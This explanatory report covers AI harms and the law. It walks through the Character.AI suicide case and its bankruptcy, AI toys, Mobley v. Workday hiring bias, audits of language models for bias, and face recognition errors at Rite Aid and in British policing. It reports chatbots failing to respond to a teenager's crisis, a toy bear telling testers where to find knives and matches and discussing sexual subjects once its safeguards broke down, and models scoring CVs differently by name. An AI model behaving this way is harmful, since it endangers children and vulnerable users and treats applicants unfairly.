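A user's earlier distress, the content of a conversation and the design of the product can all contribute to a death. A therapist had diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder, but didn't know about Character.AI and attributed his difficulties to social media. The diagnosis came months after he began using the app, so it doesn't show whether the illness led him to the chatbot, the chatbot made him ill, or each made the other worse.

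Statistics on heavy users have the same problem, because lonely and distressed people may talk to chatbots more. When a product has hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide even if the product has no effect on them. A chatbot may also persuade some people to seek help, and those cases rarely lead to a lawsuit or a news report.

In an individual case, the best evidence would be the complete, timestamped conversations, along with medical records, diaries and messages to friends from before the person began using the product. These could show whether the person was already distressed and whether the person or the chatbot introduced a harmful idea.

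Engineers could also replay the conversation up to a critical message, using the same version of the model, and generate the next reply several hundred times. They could then repeat the test without the memory feature or the romantic character. If the share of unsafe replies fell from 30% to 2%, the removed feature would be a likely cause of the original unsafe reply. The test could not show what the person would have done after receiving a different reply.

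To learn whether a safeguard prevents harm across a population, a company could introduce it for randomly chosen groups of users at different times. If 10 in every 100,000 users suffered a serious crisis each year and the safeguard halved that number, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 470,000 people in each group for a year. The largest chatbot companies have enough users, but they would also need a lawful way to find out which users had a crisis.

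Courts do not need this much certainty. A product can be one of several legal causes of a death, and a jury can divide responsibility, as it did between Tesla and the driver in Benavides.

### Is a chatbot a product?

In most American states, someone injured by a defective product can recover damages without proving that the maker was careless, a rule called strict liability. If a chatbot counts as a service, claimants generally have to prove negligence, which is harder when the company holds the evidence.

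Florida's rule comes from a legal text that lists cars, water heaters and chairs as examples of products but does not define the word. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In one case that the Garcia judge cited, a mother argued that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. She lost because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. In another, a Florida court accepted that the Lyft taxi app was a product, because the claim was that the app had distracted a driver.

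The judge in Garcia drew the same line, holding that Character.AI is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims that arise from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything.

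The line between a chatbot's design and what it says is easy to apply to age checks, which a company can add without changing the chatbot's answers. It is harder to apply to a character that insists it is human, because the company designed the character to seem human but the user experiences that design as words. A defendant could argue that almost every complaint about a chatbot is about what it said, while a claimant could reply that the company chose the training that produced those words. The claimant has the better argument where, as with GPT-4o, the maker can trace a pattern of answers to a particular change in training.

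Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as extending to AI the approach courts had begun to take to social media design. Goldman cautions in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give claimants false hope. The decision does not bind other courts, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it.

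Legislation could settle whether AI systems count as products. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify them as products nationwide and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. It would also stop developers from waiving that liability in their terms of service. The European Union has already included software in its definition of a product. Under the American bill, a family would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect contributed to the harm.

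### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A right to compensation is worth little if the company cannot pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company gave potential litigation costs as one reason. But Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures showing that it was losing money even before legal costs, because it spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025 while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

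At an auction in December, the investment company Smirks and Pangs won the Character.AI app and its AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, and some of Character.AI's legal claims, for $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). According to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, and a court would consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

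Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, and people with claims must seek payment from whatever money it has left. Character Technologies also asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). If the court agrees, families will generally be unable to sue the new owner over what happened before the sale.

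The two bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash. If that were divided among $50 million of debts and $50 million of injury claims in proportion to what each claimant is owed, claimants would receive about 45 cents on the dollar. They could receive much less, because secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy must be paid first. Families who had already received their settlement money are in a better position than those still waiting for it or those who had not yet sued. Claimants may also be able to recover money from insurers or from Google, which is not bankrupt.

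If a child's harm is discovered only years later, the deadline for filing a claim may have passed. There is some precedent for protecting people who learn of a claim late. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that General Motors' bankruptcy sale did not block defective ignition switch claims by car owners the company had failed to notify.

The sale also affects evidence. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general opposed the sale over privacy and say the company's data include 2.1 million accounts belonging to American minors. Character.AI says it will not transfer those accounts to the buyer. But deleting them could destroy the conversations a family would need to prove its case, so a court would have to keep them sealed and available to claimants.

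### AI toys

Toy makers have put the same language models into products for much younger children. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published tests of several AI toys in its annual report *Trouble in Toyland*. The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear that the company FoloToy sold with GPT-4o as its default model. Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches in a home and discussed sexual subjects in detail. PIRG found that safeguards could break down in sessions of ten minutes to an hour, a normal length of time for a child to play.

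FoloToy stopped selling its toys and began a safety review, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models for breaking OpenAI's rules. Before the end of the month, FoloToy put its Kumma bear back on sale and said it had strengthened the safeguards. The AI model runs on a server, so a company can replace it without recalling the bear, and parents cannot assume that a toy will behave as it did when somebody tested it.

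PIRG's tests showed that the toys' safeguards could fail under questioning that a curious child might attempt. The testers were adults who deliberately raised risky subjects with a handful of toys, so the results do not show how often children hear unsafe answers. In December 2025 NBC News tested five toys, and one that its seller advertised for children aged three and over gave instructions for lighting a match. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, advised in January 2026 against AI toys for children aged five and under.

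The toy maker and the model's supplier share responsibility. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, yet a toy bear used its model to talk to them. The supplier can test the model's general safeguards, but only the toy maker knows the intended customer's age, the character's instructions and how long a session can last. A test of the finished toy would cover all of these.

The mandatory US toy standard covers physical hazards such as small parts, toxic materials and fire, but does not require testing of a toy's conversations. Federal privacy law requires companies to get parental consent before collecting personal data online from children under 13, but a toy can comply and still give dangerous advice. In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on toys with built-in chatbots to give regulators time to write safety rules.

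### How 1,331 incidents involving children went wrong

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026, covers chatbots and toys along with many other systems, including image generators and school security cameras. Its researchers assigned each reported incident to the failure most directly involved in the harm:

| Group of failures | Incidents | Share | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
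| Deployment, design and governance | 779 | 59% | Breaking the norms of a setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Poor reliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

The first group includes 146 incidents in which people relied too heavily on a product or its design made it seem misleadingly human. The researchers placed Sewell Setzer's death in this group, along with a case in which a chatbot that Snap had added to an app popular with teenagers discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They conclude that testing a model alone will miss many of the problems that arise once a company makes it available to children.

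The counts support that conclusion only tentatively. Two people independently classified a sample of 150 incidents, and their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual standard for firm conclusions is above 0.80. The researchers also assigned each incident only one main failure, although several may have contributed. Sewell's case could have gone into a different category if they had classified it by the lack of a response to signs of crisis. The 228 cases of malicious use, such as classmates making fake nude images, are not malfunctions in the sense used here.

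Sexualised depictions were the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. The researchers caution that dependence may not be the smaller problem, because slow harms seldom reach the databases. Regular surveys of the same children over several years, including some who don't use chatbots, could detect growing dependence without relying on incident reports.

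## Hiring software: Mobley v. Workday and tests for discrimination

Bias in hiring software is harder to detect than a chatbot's dangerous advice to a child, which stays in the conversation for a parent or a court to read. A job applicant whom software ranks too low usually gets a short rejection email and cannot see how anyone else scored, so bias becomes visible only when somebody compares many applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched American case that began in February 2023, the two sides are still arguing over whether the data for that comparison exist.

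### How screening software ranks applicants

Applicant-screening software reads CVs and application forms, compares them with a job posting and grades each applicant. Workday, a Californian company, sells a feature called Candidate Skills Match that extracts the skills named in the posting and in the applicant's materials. The feature reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday added two more features when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs, including past applicants.

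Some employers use general-purpose language models instead, giving the model a CV and asking whether to interview the applicant. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that about one in four organisations uses automation or AI in hiring.

An employer can use the software's grades to reject everyone below a certain grade, sort the list of applicants, or show a grade beside each name. Sorting can exclude people as effectively as rejecting them. If 500 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the person in 300th place has no chance, even though the software rejected nobody. A recruiter who reads further may still follow a biased grade.

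### How bias enters

A model learns to predict a label, which is the answer attached to each training example. If the label is whether recruiters hired someone, the model learns the recruiters' prejudices along with their judgement. Amazon trained a hiring model on a decade of its own data, which showed a tendency to hire men. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, the model marked applicants down for evidence that they were women, such as a reference to an all-women college, and Amazon abandoned it.

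Hiring software can discriminate even when sex, race and age are deleted from its data, because other details can stand in for them. A degree from 1995 suggests that an applicant is over 40, and a postcode or college can suggest race. A gap in employment may reflect an illness. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". Even if that is true, the tools could still put older applicants at a disadvantage through details such as graduation year.

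Unrepresentative data cause a different problem, because a model trained on few examples from a group learns less about which people in that group would do well. The model's overall accuracy can hide this. If 95% of the test cases come from one group, a model that is right 90% of the time for that group and 60% of the time for everyone else still has an overall accuracy of 88.5%.

Language models can be biased before an employer supplies any data. They learn from text in which certain names appear more often alongside certain jobs or qualities, and those associations can affect how they rate a CV.

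### A health score that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known demonstration of a badly chosen label comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial score that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The score predicted the cost of a patient's treatment as a substitute for how ill the patient would be. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The score therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted costs well for both groups.

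The researchers had records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one teaching hospital. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

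Those two percentages show the size of the disparity. In a separate test, the researchers trained new models with different labels. Predicting chronic illnesses instead of cost raised the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%, a large improvement but a smaller one than the simulation might suggest.

The manufacturer, which journalists identified as Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a score that combined predictions of health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new score reduced this difference by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, demanding that it show the original score was not discriminatory or stop using it.

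### What Mobley alleges

Derek Mobley began his case with only his own rejections, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues could compare each patient's score with the patient's later health. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he graduated from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his allegations, which Judge Rita Lin had to treat as true at that stage.

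Since 2017 Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday, and every company had turned him down. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that allegedly mirrored the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for a job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression are likely to do worse on them.

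A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer sent it, but not that the computer discriminated. It may have applied an employer's rule rejecting anyone who lacks a particular certificate. A long run of rejections is also hard to interpret. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success and the results were independent, only about one applicant in 2,600 would be rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance were 2%, which is plausible for a competitive job, about one in eight would be.

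Workday denies discriminating. It says its tools compare applicants' qualifications with the job's requirements, and that employers choose which features to switch on and whom to reject.

### When a vendor is the employer's agent

American employment law covers employers and their agents, and Workday argued that as a software vendor it was neither. In July 2024 Judge Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had done this.

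Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She also considered a vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would not know about the screening, so it could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and no one would be liable for it unless the vendor counted as an agent.

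The argument for holding the vendor liable is strongest when its model determines the ranking and the employer cannot inspect it, and weaker when the employer chooses the criteria and ignores the grades. Workday's liability may therefore depend on how each employer used the software, which makes it harder to decide thousands of claims together.

Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had intended to discriminate and that it was an employment agency, but let Mobley continue with his disparate impact claim. Disparate impact is a legal theory that covers practices which look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. Mobley does not have to prove intent, but he must show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that it caused the disparity. Even then, a defendant can try to justify the practice, for example as necessary for the job.

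In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

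### The collective age claim

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective claim for applicants aged 40 and over who had used Workday's platform since September 2020. They have to opt in to join. Lin reasoned that the main issue, whether Workday's AI puts people over 40 at a disadvantage, was common to all of them despite their different qualifications. An applicant graded "low" by Candidate Skills Match, for example, could count as having been denied a recommendation.

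To get the collective approved, the plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations of a common policy. Approval let them notify other applicants, but Lin did not decide that the software had discriminated. People Matters reported that Workday also wanted to leave HiredScore out of the collective, calling it a "separate product" on different technology, but Lin included it.

The age claim could also fail on a later appeal, even if the plaintiffs prove a disparity. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue for disparate impact under the federal age discrimination law. Those rulings do not bind courts in California, and Lin rejected that reading of the law in March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

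Federal agencies are unlikely to bring similar cases. In April 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not change the statutes Mobley is suing under.

### The missing data

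Workday has tested its software for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data, because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to organise their tests in the same way. This protects candid legal advice, but it also lets a company tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people it tests the software on.

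The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. But some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. On 10 November Workday opposed certification and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those people. It also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age and that their expert gave no opinion on causation.

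Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems. People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their accounts would consist mostly of rejections whether or not the software was biased. A fair comparison would include every applicant. If birth dates are missing, graduation dates could give approximate ages, as they did when lawyers identified applicants for an age discrimination case against Google.

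No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Lin has found some allegations plausible enough to proceed, and will hear both November motions on 9 March 2027.

### Selection rates

With complete data, analysts would probably start by comparing selection rates. Suppose software advances 30% of men and 20% of women to an interview:

20% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.67

Since 1978, American agencies have used a four-fifths guideline, which generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This tool would need to advance at least 24% of women to meet it. The guideline covers race, sex and ethnic group but not age, although anyone can calculate the same ratio for older and younger applicants.

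The ratio does not depend on sample size. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap of ten percentage points or more would arise by chance about one time in ten with 100 of each, but almost never with 1,000 of each.

Combining data from different jobs can also create a disparity where none exists. Suppose one employer advances half its applicants and another advances a tenth, and both ignore age. If 800 of 1,000 younger applicants choose the first employer and 800 of 1,000 older applicants choose the second, 42% of the younger group and 18% of the older group will advance, a ratio of 0.43. Workday's argument that a court must examine each job separately therefore has some merit. Analysts can avoid much of the problem by comparing people who applied for the same job and then combining the results.

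### Audits with matched CVs

Real applicants differ in many ways, so even in a careful comparison, a gap in their results may reflect qualifications rather than bias. Researchers avoid this problem by sending out identical CVs with different names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2004 field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan found that White-sounding names received 50% more interview callbacks than Black-sounding ones, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67.

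Researchers can now run the same test on a language model thousands of times, but their results conflict. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models tended to give women higher scores and Black men lower scores than White men with similar qualifications. These differences would change the chance of being hired by an estimated one to three percentage points.

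Karvonen and Marks reported a larger bias, which for Black men ran in the opposite direction, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. Simple instructions not to discriminate worked until the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to accept only the best candidates. The models then favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) includes this result in its summary of conflicting audits.

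A newer audit found a much smaller effect in at least one model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each of at least a dozen models 24,024 pairs of CVs, one with a Black-sounding name and one with a White-sounding name, and asked whether to call each applicant back. Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model, favoured Black applicants by 1.04 percentage points, or about 250 more callbacks than White applicants received.

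Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tests themselves. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of an audit can affect the result about as much as demographic bias does. A model that scores two applicants 81 and 82 has barely distinguished between them, but if the employer's cut-off is 82, only one gets an interview. The gap between two groups' selection rates also means little without the rates themselves. Rates of 30% and 42% give a ratio of 0.71, below the four-fifths guideline, while rates of 80% and 92%, also 12 points apart, give 0.87.

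These audits show that a name alone can change a language model's decision, and that the direction of the bias is unpredictable. They provide little evidence about Workday's products, which the researchers did not test, or about age bias, because names are a poor indicator of age. An audit for age bias would have to vary details such as graduation dates while keeping the amount of relevant experience the same.

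### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even with perfect data, people can disagree about what equal treatment requires. An employer may want recommendations to be equally reliable for every group, which means equal precision (the share of recommended applicants who are qualified). Qualified applicants may care more about equal sensitivity (the share of qualified applicants whom the software recommends). A third possible standard is an equal false positive rate (the share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends).

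Let *p* be a group's base rate, meaning the proportion of its applicants who are qualified. Let *s* be the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *v* the precision. The software correctly recommends a proportion *ps* of the whole group and wrongly recommends (1 − *p*)*f*, so:

*v* = *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Solving for the false positive rate gives:

*f* = *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

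If precision and sensitivity are both 80%, this reduces to *f* = 0.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*). A group with a base rate of 50% must have a false positive rate of 20%, and a group with a base rate of 20% must have one of 5%. The same result in numbers of people, for 1,000 applicants in each group, is:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 160 |
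| Unqualified and recommended | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified member of group A is four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified member of group B. The selection-rate ratio is 0.4, half the guideline's threshold of 0.8. To reach that threshold, the software would have to recommend 400 people from group B. Since only 200 are qualified, its precision for that group could not exceed 50%.

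Chouldechova described this relationship in a 2017 study of scores that predict reoffending. When base rates differ, better software can reduce the conflict, but only software that makes no mistakes can remove it. Somebody therefore has to decide which errors matter most. Unequal false positive rates do more harm in face recognition, where a false positive can lead to a false accusation, than in hiring, where it gives an unqualified person an interview.

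The base rates may be wrong. If "qualified" means that a manager gave someone a good review, and managers underrate members of group B, part of the gap between 50% and 20% comes from the managers' bias. An employer who insists on equal precision will preserve that bias. Employers should check what the "qualified" label measures before choosing between fairness criteria.

### Remedies

Changing the label has some of the strongest evidence behind it, because Optum's test reproduced the problem and reduced it on a very large set of patients. It is harder in hiring. An employer could train a model to predict job performance instead of past hiring decisions, but the employer has performance data only for the people it hired. Performance reviews may also be biased, and more objective measures, such as how long people stay or how much they sell, cover only part of most jobs.

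Reweighting keeps each training example's label but changes how much the example counts. Suppose a company hired 300 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women, or 40% overall. Counting each hired woman twice and each rejected woman 0.75 times gives women a weighted hiring rate of 40%, and similar weights can bring men to the same figure. The model is then less likely to learn that being a woman predicts rejection. However, *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found that the results of such methods could change considerably depending on how the data was divided between training and testing. Reweighting also requires records of each applicant's group, which employers may not have for age or disability.

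Setting a different cut-off score for each group is the most direct way to equalise selection rates or sensitivity. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from doing this on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can instead lower the cut-off for everyone. This requires more interviews, but it often narrows the gap between groups and gives recruiters a chance to find good applicants whom the software underrated.

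Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in language models more by changing the models' internal calculations than by instructing them to be fair. They identified patterns of activity that represented race and gender and neutralised them while the model was running. This reduced the gaps between groups to below one percentage point in most tests and below 2.5 in all of them. An employer that only sends CVs to a commercial model cannot do this itself, because it has no access to the model's internals. Removing names is easier, but leaves colleges, clubs and dates on the CV.

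Audits can show whether a model needs correcting. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary, including selection-rate ratios by sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Penalties are at most $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills.

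Compliance appears to be low. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers. It applies only where software replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors had found at least 17 potential cases in the same group. The law does not require audits to cover age or disability, so even full compliance would not test the claim against Workday, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

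## Face recognition in shops and policing

Face recognition can single out a shopper who doesn't know that a camera is comparing their face with a list of suspected thieves. It can also single out someone whose old custody photograph resembles a burglar on CCTV. A wrong match can get an innocent person thrown out of a shop or arrested.

### How software compares faces

Shops and police use one-to-many search, in which software compares a new picture, called the probe, with a gallery of known faces. Face unlock on a phone compares the new picture with only one stored face.

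In both cases, a neural network turns each photograph into a template, a list of typically several hundred numbers. During training, the network learns to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. The software then calculates how similar two templates are. A common measure treats the lists *a* and *b* as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

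similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

For templates of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The software reports a match if the similarity score reaches a threshold. Makers scale their scores differently, so a threshold of 0.8 in one product may be stricter or looser than 0.8 in another.

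The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows what moving the threshold does. The laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database:

| Threshold | Searches that found a person who was in the gallery | Searches that returned a false match for a person who was not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
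| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds fewer than one extra person in 100 but makes false matches 12 times as common.

False matches also increase with the size of the gallery, because each face in it is another chance of a mistake. If the software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 1,000 faces has about a 0.1% chance of a false match, and a search of 10,000 has about a 1% chance.

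### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a shop has 100,000 visits, 20 of them by people on its watchlist. The software detects 90% of those 20 and falsely matches 0.1% of everybody else:

20 × 0.9 = 18 correct alerts

99,980 × 0.001 ≈ 100 wrong alerts

Only 18 of the 118 alerts, or about 15%, are correct, even though the software clears 99.9% of innocent visitors. There are so many more innocent visitors than thieves that the 0.1% flagged by mistake outnumber the thieves it catches.

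For a group with a false match rate ten times as high, the same 100,000 visits would produce about 1,000 wrong alerts, and fewer than 2% of alerts would be correct. If one innocent visitor in five belonged to that group, its members would receive about 200 of the 280 wrong alerts.

A stricter threshold can change the result greatly. If it cut the detection rate to 70% and the false match rate to 0.001%, the shop would get 14 correct alerts and one wrong one. It would miss four more people on its watchlist but wrongly flag about 99 fewer visitors.

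### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of theft. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the system falsely tagged customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of colour. The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, accused the company of failing to take reasonable precautions.

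Rite Aid built its watchlist from low-quality images, often from security cameras, and did not tell customers about the system. The software alerted employees when someone entering a shop resembled a face on the list, according to Insurance Journal's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023). Zahn's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* (2023) reported that the FTC's complaint alleged thousands of false matches. Employees confronted customers, banned some of them and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

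The FTC said Rite Aid did not adequately train the employees who operated the system or warn them that it could produce false matches. An employee who does not know this has little reason to doubt an alert, even if most are wrong. The company later switched to a product that let employees report a "bad match". It required them to do so but did nothing to enforce this. It also did not track how often alerts were wrong, so it could not tell whether its threshold was too low or which shops had the worst problems.

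The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. If the company later wants to use such a system for certain purposes, it must first set up a programme to monitor the risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology*. Because Rite Aid settled, no court tested the allegations.

The order binds only Rite Aid, but it shows other American retailers which precautions the FTC expects. In November 2026 the British government announced plans for a legal code for businesses, including shops, that use face recognition against crime (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Algorithms have become more accurate since 2023, but even with a better one, Rite Aid would have needed to train its employees and remove the blurred pictures from its watchlist.

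### The test of Britain's police database

British police run about 25,000 retrospective face recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). "Retrospective" means that they search after a crime, usually with a picture from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera.

NPL's test, published in December 2025, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery contained about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The researchers ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's picture in the gallery and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

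Large differences between groups appeared when the right person was missing from the gallery, so that any match was false:

| Group | False matches at a threshold of 0.80 | People found at a threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |

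With men and women combined, the false match rates at 0.80 were 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At 0.90 there were no false matches in any group, but the algorithm missed 13% of Black people, 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people. The stricter setting removed the inequality that could lead to false accusations but left a smaller one in how often the algorithm missed people.

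The false match rate for Black people was about 137 times the rate for White people, but that ratio is very imprecise. The standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if the rate were based on a single false match. It is much more certain that the rates differ, since chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 tests.

A false match harms the person in the gallery who resembles the suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the harm to each group also depends on whom the police are looking for. NPL estimated that if searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, although they account for only about 1% of the arrests in NPL's data. White men would make up 29% of the false candidates, although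 they account for 69% of the arrests.

### How police and government responded

Police chiefs knew about the bias over a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

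Whether that reversal was reasonable depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But NPL used clear photographs. Correct matches from blurred CCTV stills also score low, so the higher threshold may have made the police miss many real suspects. The police could have checked this by following up a sample of the lost leads. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold the police now use.

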